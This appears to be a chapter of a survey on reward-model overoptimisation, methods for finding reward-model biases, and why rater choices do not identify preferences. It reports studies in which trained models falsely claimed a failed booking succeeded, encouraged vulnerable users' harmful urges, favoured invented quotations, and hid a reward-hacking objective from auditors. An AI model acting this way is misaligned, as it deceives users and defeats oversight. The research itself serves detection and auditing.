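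### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Researchers had seen for years that optimising too hard against a reward model eventually makes answers worse, but human judgements were too expensive to chart the effect in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

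The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

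Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. The researchers caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

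Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, then the gold score still rises by half a point, on average, for each point gained on the proxy. For the gold score to fall, the errors must be distributed differently, such as when a few very bad answers get very high proxy scores.

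Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve. Models with a loose KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

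Answer length was part of the problem. It explained much more of DPO's implied reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity relies on simple features. But correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so the models had also exploited other features.

More recent work asks how far a developer can safely go. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which pushing best-of-N too far is certain to reduce true quality, and proposes a method for choosing the strength of selection instead of making N as large as possible. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the limit to the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the best achievable gain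 grows roughly as

√(smaller of log M and K)

The budget K should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of n random scores rises very slowly with n. Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, √(log M) rises by only 40%. The formula fitted the highest gold scores closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They have not yet tested it with human choices or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

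In one version of the experiment, random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and the gains still followed a similar curve. A shared bias towards agreement among raters would not average out as this noise did, and these experiments could not detect one because they use the gold model to define a good answer. More comparisons let a developer optimise harder, which helps if the raters are right but does harm on any prompt where they are wrong.

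### Training on users' own ratings

Users' ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, but they give a policy more to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users of a live assistant will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates of the assistant, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rates. The paper still advises developers to combine the score with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score alone mostly captures positive tone.

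Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what could happen without such checks. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, using a method related to DPO that learns from single rated answers instead of pairs. In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking and the booking tool failed. Users could not see what the tool did, and they tended to rate an answer lower if it mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

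In another setting, users describe a harmful urge to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The researchers made a small share of these users easily swayed, so that they rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% were easily swayed, the policy learned to encourage those users while still advising the others properly. The covariance formula explains this because it applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt includes what users have revealed about themselves. Encouragement has a positive reward gap in some conversations and a negative one in the rest, so the policy that earns the most reward treats the two groups differently.

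Such behaviour is hard to detect from averages, because even if a model completely changes how it treats 2% of users, the overall rate moves by at most two percentage points. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the policy trained with 2% of users swayable scored no worse than the original model.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success but left the policy steering users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

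All the users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers had written their profiles to make some of them gullible or independent. The results show what the training method can learn from such ratings, but they don't measure how many real users would give them. Paid raters should be harder to target individually, because the policy's input usually contains no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many raters share. That protection weakens when raters judge their own conversations with the model, since their messages can reveal who they are.

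## How reward-model biases are found

A developer can look for biases in a reward model before training any policy on its scores. The simplest method requires only a collection of scored answers. In the most demanding one, teams of investigators examine a trained model without being told what is wrong with it.

### Comparing average scores

One way to test for a bias is to compare the rewards for answers that have a feature with the rewards for answers that lack it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this the naive method because it confuses the feature's effect with the effects of other features that occur with it.

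Suppose a reward model deducts two points from film reviews that contain typos, and its scores don't depend on whether a review is positive or negative. If 60% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones contain typos, the negative reviews lose 1.2 points on average and the positive ones 0.2. Positive reviews then score one point higher because they have fewer typos, not because of their sentiment. A regression can separate the two features if the developer has measured both, as Sharma and colleagues did with their 23 features, but it can't adjust for a feature that nobody listed.

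Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a sentiment classifier, whose output should depend very little on length. They treated its output as a reward and resampled film reviews so that a growing share of the long ones were positive. The reward gap between long and short reviews changed sharply with the sampling, although the classifier stayed the same.

The reward gap can still help predict the effect of training, because training increases any behaviour that correlates with high reward, as the covariance formula in the previous section shows. If a policy's negative reviews contain more typos than its positive ones, training on this reward model will make its reviews more positive. To predict this, the developer has to measure the gap on the policy's own answers, because the correlations may differ in other collections. The gap for sentiment doesn't show that the reward model responds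 to typos, which a developer needs to know to repair it.

### Changing one feature at a time

Counterfactual pairs isolate the feature. Its effect on the reward is

effect = average of (r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without it))

where the two versions of y are otherwise identical. The average can cover all answers, only those that originally had the feature, or only those that lacked it. Reber and colleagues found that these averages can differ substantially. A developer who fears that training will add lists to plain prose should look at answers that started without lists.

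Ordinary data contain almost no pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, so researchers have a language model rewrite existing answers. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o, for example, to make an answer longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o still corrected typos nearly every time, whatever the instruction. When an answer was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until the researchers added an instruction not to. Some features also make no sense for some texts. When GPT-4o was asked to vary the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced one about folding them "so that they're annoyingly the same size".

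Small improvements are harder to notice and remove than obvious blunders, and they do more damage because they push the scores in a consistent direction.

### Rewriting twice

The method in *RATE* has a language model rewrite each answer twice, first to switch the feature being tested and then to switch it back. It compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. In one example, the text is a film review and the feature is whether it starts with a vowel, which should not affect its quality.

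| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | Yes | −5.6 |

GPT-4o's first rewrite no longer starts with a vowel, but it also corrects the typos. Comparing the original with this rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. The second rewrite starts with a vowel again and keeps the corrections, so comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

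To see when this works in general, write the reward as a sum:

r = f(feature, fixed properties) + g(incidental properties)

A rewrite leaves the fixed properties, such as topic, unchanged, but may alter the incidental ones, such as typos. For an answer that originally has the feature, the two comparisons measure

one rewrite: f(with) − f(without) + g(original) − g(first rewrite)

two rewrites: f(with) − f(without) + g(second rewrite) − g(first rewrite)

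In the example, g is two points lower for the original than for either rewrite. With two rewrites, the g terms cancel on average if the language model makes the same kinds of incidental changes in both directions. The sum also requires that the reward for an incidental change, such as correcting a typo, be the same whether or not the answer has the feature. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these two conditions.

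The conditions can fail, for example, if the language model adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. The effect of the headings then doesn't cancel, and the estimated effect of length includes it.

The review above comes from a test in which Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. As they added more, the reward gap and the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

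Double rewriting also changes the results for real reward models. On several high-ranking ones, the naive method gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. For example, ArmoRM gave 0.134 to a scrappy list of the advantages of solid-state drives, 0.174 to a longer rewrite and 0.163 to a second rewrite that made it shorter again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would attribute the whole gain of 0.040 to length, but comparing the two rewrites attributes only 0.010 to it. The rest came from changes that the second rewrite kept, presumably including the correction of "ssd's" to "SSDs".

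The size of a reward model's length bias depends on how researchers measure it, and so does the apparent success of a repair. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. This is too broad as a general conclusion, because Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting and still found that their reward models chose longer answers much more often than people did. NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several biases of FsfairX, including length. Double rewriting showed less improvement than the naive method did, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

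Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so expense is rarely an obstacle. The method works only for features that a language model can change without changing much else, and researchers have to read the rewrites to judge whether it has done so. It also tests only features that somebody has already thought of.

### Letting a model propose the features

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automate the search for candidate biases. They studied the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, also used in the tests of hedging and agreement above. They count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the reward on average and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature less than half the time.

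The search starts from 20 handwritten topics, such as dream interpretation, medical advice and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. Language models generate user prompts on each topic, six open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that set the high-scoring ones apart. Wang and colleagues reversed the scores this model saw so it would look for features of bad answers. They also didn't mention reward models to it, because it might then have just listed biases it knew from its training text.

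The search runs for five rounds, starting with about 64 candidate features. In each round, a rewriting model adds each feature to existing answers, and the reward model and the judge compare the versions. The search discards the weakest share of candidates on each measure and keeps those that best combine high reward with low approval from the judge. A language model then writes four variations of each survivor for the next round.

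The researchers test the remaining features on new prompts, using three rewriting models from different companies, which are less likely to make the same unintended changes. They then remove duplicates and keep only the features they think people would find undesirable. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. On a further set of unseen prompts, the reward model's preference for the feature and the judge's preference against it were both statistically significant for 10 of the 17.

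Wang and colleagues saved money by comparing each rewrite with the original answer instead of a second rewrite. If several rewriting models also corrected a mistake in the original, the effect of that correction would be attributed to the feature. To prevent this, they told the models not to fix existing mistakes. When asked to check whether the pairs differed only in the intended feature, GPT-5 mini gave the vast majority 9 or 10 out of 10.

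Searching by topic can reveal preferences that an overall test would miss. When the researchers tested seven formatting features on a broad mix of prompts, the reward model favoured only bold type. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

### Triple spaces and invented details

The strangest result came from questions about political events and politicians. The reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The search reached this feature in four steps:

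| Step | Feature | Average change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward. The search kept them because each round discards only a limited share of the candidates, and a variation of a variation then turned out to be a bias. The search started from a typo that happened to appear in one of the sampled answers. Each step used a different batch of prompts, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 doesn't show that triple spaces get less reward than other extra spacing. On other topics, the bias appeared for most kinds of conversational prompt, but not all.

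Invented details are a more serious problem. For questions about plausible but made-up events, the search proposed adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. One user asked whether a newspaper had published a correction, and the original answer said it couldn't provide such information. The rewrite added that "editor-in-chief Jane Doe" had said, "That's false."

Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias toward specific, subtly false details about the event, and wrote their own description of it. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 points corresponds to winning 93% of comparisons. They speculate that such rewards may help explain why the models of Wen and colleagues became more convincing. The search can find a special case of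 a bias without describing the bias itself, so someone still has to read the pairs.

The search can miss biases too. Wang and colleagues planted three artificial biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for answers that open with "Sure" or "Certainly". The proposing model often identified the planted feature even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the bonus. It did worse when nearly all or almost none of the sampled answers had the feature. Repeated variation should help with rare features. Five rounds found more and stronger biases than a single round with the same total of 320 candidates, but the researchers ran each version only once.

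A bias found this way may never affect a policy. If the base policy never puts three spaces between words, training has no such outputs to reinforce. A bias toward invented details is a greater risk, because language models already produce them.

### When the judge shares the bias

The search relies on another model to judge what counts as undesirable, and this is its weak point. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and broadly aligned with human values, and they print examples so that readers can check its judgments. Few readers would dispute that triple spaces and invented quotations are undesirable.

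Other candidates are more debatable, such as suggesting that someone distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, or adding a sentence on what would change the assistant's view of a political question. In one pair, a user asks for confirmation that the rapper Tupac is alive. The original response is a bare refusal, and the rewrite adds the suggestion to speak to a professional. This may be patronising, but a developer could have asked for it. Whether it is a fault depends on the developer's guidelines and on what users want, and the judge's verdict doesn't establish either.

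A bias that the judge shares is a bigger problem, because the search discards it. If the reward model and the judge both favour a feature, the judge prefers it more than half the time, so it doesn't meet the definition of a bias. The search could easily miss sycophancy, since the judge models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the agreeable version of an answer far more often than people did. The search finds only disagreement between two models, and Wang and colleagues note that the same procedure could compare any two models, even if neither is better.

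Human judges could replace the judge model at the end of the search, when only 17 features remain and the number of comparisons is manageable. This would catch false alarms, but it would not recover biases that the search had already discarded because the judge model rated them favorably.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a related approach that starts by explaining individual scores. The researchers took 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, generated possible reasons for each result and used counterfactual tests to filter them. Six possible biases remained, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

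### Reading the preference data

A developer can also look for the source of a bias in the preference data. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) prompt language models to write principles that explain a set of choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder instead and report more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

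A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a long list of numbers using only a few features at a time. Movva and colleagues convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the two answers in each pair differ. The researchers keep a description only if a second model uses it to label 300 other pairs and those labels correlate with the feature.

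They then estimate how each feature z relates to the raters' choices:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + β × z + γ × difference in length)

This resembles the formula that Sharma and colleagues used, except that here the features come from the data. Across seven data sets, the features captured an average of 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

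The table gives the estimated change in how often an answer wins when it has the feature, with length held constant.

| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
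| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Some of these preferences conflict. Voters in Chatbot Arena strongly disliked refusals, often choosing unsafe answers instead, while raters in hh-rlhf preferred answers that avoided harmful requests. A developer who mixes the two data sets trains the reward model on contradictory choices.

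When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability figure, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the raters in Community Alignment placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic and apply the penalty where sustainability matters. As the researchers point out, a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the raters' choices.

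The method also separates what raters preferred from what they were offered. If both answers in every pair express secular values, the raters' choices can't show whether they would have favoured traditional ones. In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 models, they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment used one model with instructions to express diverse values, and its answers differed more in content. Developers can check how the answers differ before paying anyone to compare them.

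Movva and colleagues tested whether voters' choices about refusals in Chatbot Arena caused a reward model to score poorly on safety. The model, trained on the Arena data, scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. The safety score rose to 46.2%, and the other scores stayed about the same. The original labels on those pairs had therefore caused much of the poor safety performance, although reversing them replaced the voters' judgements with the researchers' own.

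The analysis excludes questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness may be the main factor in how raters choose between those answers, and embeddings probably don't capture it. The analysis therefore cannot show whether raters reward false claims or agreement with a user's factual mistakes.

### Features inside the model

Sparse autoencoders can also break down a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to examine which features preference-based training relies on. The researchers left two Gemma 2 models unchanged and trained an add-on that could only turn interpretable features up or down. The training objective was related to DPO but did not use a base policy.

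The researchers then cancelled the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time and measured how much the training loss rose. Style features covered formatting such as punctuation and lists, and alignment features covered concepts such as honesty, safety and ethics. In the 2-billion-parameter model, cancelling the style changes raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while cancelling the alignment changes raised it only to 2.63. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 for style and to 2.67 for alignment. Per feature, the rise for style was about 37 times the rise for alignment in the smaller model and nearly six times in the larger one.

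This is a causal test of what lowered the loss, but the training was unusual. The add-on reduced the larger model's score on school mathematics problems from about 76% to zero, which ordinary preference-based training of the same model did not do. The labels in this version of the UltraFeedback data came from ArmoRM, a reward model, so a reliance on style may reflect ArmoRM's scoring more than people's preferences. Another model sorted the features into style and alignment, and in some cases its labels agreed only moderately with human labels.

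Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model, so that the score is a weighted sum of feature activations:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

A developer can see exactly how much each feature added to an answer's score. Lowering a feature's weight changes only the scores of answers in which that feature is active. But GPT-4o infers the features' names from examples, so a name can be wrong even when the feature's contribution is calculated exactly. The method also requires training a new reward model and doesn't explain an existing one. Wang and colleagues looked for sparse features that raised the reward undesirably, and report that their first experiments were less fruitful than their search with rewritten answers.

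### Scoring every possible word

Every method so far depends on which answers someone collected or generated. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoid this by having a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-token answer. This method revealed the preferences for "Love" and "Freedom" described earlier. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3, including emojis, fragments of computer code and words in many languages. Sorting the scores gives the highest- and lowest-scoring of all possible one-token answers.

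The same approach is less informative for a finished policy. When the researchers ranked tokens by the probability that fine-tuned models gave them, common words such as "The" and "A" came near the top because they often begin sentences. A reward model avoids this problem because it scores the complete answer.

Testing every possible answer is feasible only when answers are very short, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers. Movva and colleagues object that it is unclear how results from one-word answers carry over to realistic prompts, and that the method doesn't examine the data used to train the reward model.

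### Blind audits

When any of these methods finds nothing, the developer can't tell whether the reward model is sound or the search was poor. Marks and colleagues addressed this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by creating a known problem to search for. They trained a model to exploit biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods developed during this exercise informed later audits of production models.

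The model first trained on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote. It then trained on answers that exploited many of these biases, and reinforcement learning strengthened both the exploitation and the concealment.

Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B and published the model and its training data. They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. A classifier counted how many applicable biases each answer exploited, and the researchers paired high-count answers with low-count ones. They left five biases out of this training, but the model learned to exploit those too, so it had learned something more general than the specific biases it was trained on. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring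 answers generalised less well.

A second round of DPO trained the model to hide its objective. Before this, an automated interrogator run by Claude often got the model to explain that its odd habits came from biases in reward models. Afterwards, the model almost never gave this explanation, even when the interrogator already knew the objective or could write the opening words of the model's reply.

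The researchers also tried two indirect methods from the original study by Marks and colleagues. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In the other, it continues a third-person text about an assistant that behaves strangely, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. In the original study, the first method revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. On the new model, with 100 samples each, both essentially failed. A method that works 1.2% of the time would find nothing in 100 samples about 30% of the time, so only the second method's failure is clear evidence of a difference.

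These interviews are a poor guide to auditing an ordinary policy. The model with planted biases was trained on text about them and could describe them until it learned not to. A policy that picked up a habit in ordinary training may be unable to describe it, in which case an auditor would have to find the habit in the policy's behaviour or activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with activations. They took a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents, and examined the 20 features that were most active at the start of the assistant's answers. One feature was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding a country's population in brackets, using needless decimals or recommending a film. It was also active on the synthetic documents about reward models. In the original model, the same feature responded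 mainly to technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective. The researchers knew what they were looking for and did not repeat the game with blind teams, so they are unsure whether the feature would have led anyone to the answer.

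## Why choices alone do not reveal preferences

A developer who finds that raters choose confident answers still doesn't know whether the raters want confidence. Their choices reflect both what they want and anything that distorts those choices, such as failing to notice an error. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several explanations would fit the choices equally well, even with unlimited data.

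### One number, two unknowns

Take pairs of answers that differ only in whether they sound confident. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often raters choose the confident version depends on a single number, the log-odds d. That number is the sum of v, the log-odds if nothing distorted the raters' choices, and b, the shift that bias adds:

d = v + b

The preference data record only the choices, so they can reveal d but not how it divides into v and b. Suppose raters choose the confident version 73% of the time, which makes d equal to 1.0. At least three explanations fit:

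| Preference v | Bias b | Predicted choice of the confident version | Choice without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 73% | 55% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 73% | 38% |

If the confident version wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons, the log-likelihood is −582 for all three rows. We can estimate d to within about 0.14 with 1,000 comparisons and to within 0.014 with 100,000. Neither sample size helps us choose between the rows, although in the last row raters would prefer the hedged version if nothing distorted their choices.

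A developer can get a single estimate of v by assuming in advance how large preferences and biases tend to be. If both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of v is 0.5. If the standard deviation of biases is instead 0.5, the best estimate is 0.8. Even with unlimited comparisons, v remains uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.71 under the first assumption and 0.45 under the second.

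Writing d as a sum is a weak assumption, because b can stand for any difference between the raters' actual choices and their undistorted ones, but defining an undistorted choice is harder.

### When nobody knows how a person chooses

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour:

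p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, observed behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Researchers usually escape results of this kind by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any complete explanation can also generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour alone. But some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that description. A rater who always picks the confident answer might:

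- want nothing, and pick confident answers by a fixed rule
- want only to make exactly these choices, and succeed every time
- want to avoid exactly these choices, and fail every time

Favouring simpler explanations can't distinguish a sensible account of what someone wants from its opposite. If we reverse every want and also assume the person pursues the opposite of what they want, the predicted behaviour is the same, and the program describing the person is only slightly longer.

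The realistic explanation of people's choices is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds. Nobody has written the realistic explanation down, though, so its greater length is only a conjecture.

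The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. The simplicity result also requires a programming language that expresses basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few characters. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show that the same choice can fit opposite preferences. Alice has a strong hand that only one possible hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

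When a rater picks a confident wrong answer, the choice alone doesn't reveal whether they like the tone or want the truth and take the tone as a sign of it.

### When the model of choice is correct

Some ambiguity remains even if the developer knows exactly how people's wants determine their choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions would fit each of several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data and people whose choices follow the assumed model of choice. They study tasks with several steps, each of which can earn a reward.

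| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Almost everything except which actions are best |
| Demonstrations by an expert with Boltzmann noise | When some of the reward arrives, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Comparisons without errors | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some tasks much more |
| Comparisons with Boltzmann noise | Only the rewards for steps that cannot happen |

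Boltzmann noise means that a person's errors follow the same exponential formula as the Bradley–Terry model. The comparisons in the table cover stretches of behaviour of any length.

Noisy comparisons reveal more about preferences than perfect ones. Suppose three answers are worth 3, 2 and 0 points to a rater. A rater who never errs reveals only the order of the answers. A rater with Boltzmann noise chooses the best answer over the middle one 73% of the time and the middle one over the worst 88% of the time. These rates reveal the gaps of one and two points. This inference works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and strength, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to match such models perfectly.

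Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to raters' choices and treating its scores as preferences assumes that those choices are unbiased, even though raters may miss errors in confident answers.

Ambiguity does no harm when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same ideal policy. For example, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores does not change the ideal policy. How the reward is divided between v and b does matter, because the three values of v in the first table lead to different ideal policies.

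### When raters differ

A data set usually combines choices from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or any irrationality in the choice.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, a reward model that can give each answer any score, and a small penalty on extreme scores.

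Suppose 60% of raters value directness and 40% value caution, and they compare three answers to the same question:

| Answer | Rank for the direct group (60%) | Rank for the cautious group (40%) | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| Brief hedge | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Long hedge | 3 | 2 | 20% |

Although 60% of raters prefer the direct answer to the brief hedge, the reward model scores the brief hedge highest because raters always prefer it to the long hedge. Without the long hedge in the data, the direct answer would score 0.41 points higher than the brief hedge. The learned ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included.

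Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting what they want. If everyone in the direct group claimed to like the brief hedge least, its average win rate would fall to 40%, the long hedge's would rise to 50%, and the direct answer would come first with 60%. The choices would misrepresent even the raters' immediate preferences.

Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters to the user. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on the choices of its users, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain ten. Mentioning it helps by 1.2 units on average, but the answer that leaves it out wins 80% of comparisons and gets a reward score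 1.39 points higher. If the low-income students gained only one unit, the average effect would be −0.6 units, but the choices would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

Some hidden influences do not distort the ranking. If hidden context adds independent errors with the same ordinary distribution to every answer's value, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. The strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe would not meet this condition, because it would favour answers that validate the user.

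Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score, and the distribution is wide where raters' choices conflict. They tested it on hh-rlhf, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop revealed the conflict even though the reward model had no information about which instructions the raters followed.

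A wide distribution does not show whether raters have different values or make different mistakes. If all the raters miss the same errors, their choices agree and the method detects no conflict.

### When the system changes what people want

Using an assistant can change what a person wants, whereas we have so far treated v as fixed and hard to measure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such changes with a reward function that can vary at every step, partly in response to what the system does.

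In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob dislikes them and values the first exposure at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. Over three steps, the total is +100. Carroll and colleagues show that the best policy depends on which of Bob's evaluations the system tries to satisfy:

| Evaluation that counts | Best policy when Bob starts out disliking conspiracies |
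|---|---|
| The one Bob has at each moment | Convert him, if there are at least three steps |
| The one he has at the start | Leave him alone |
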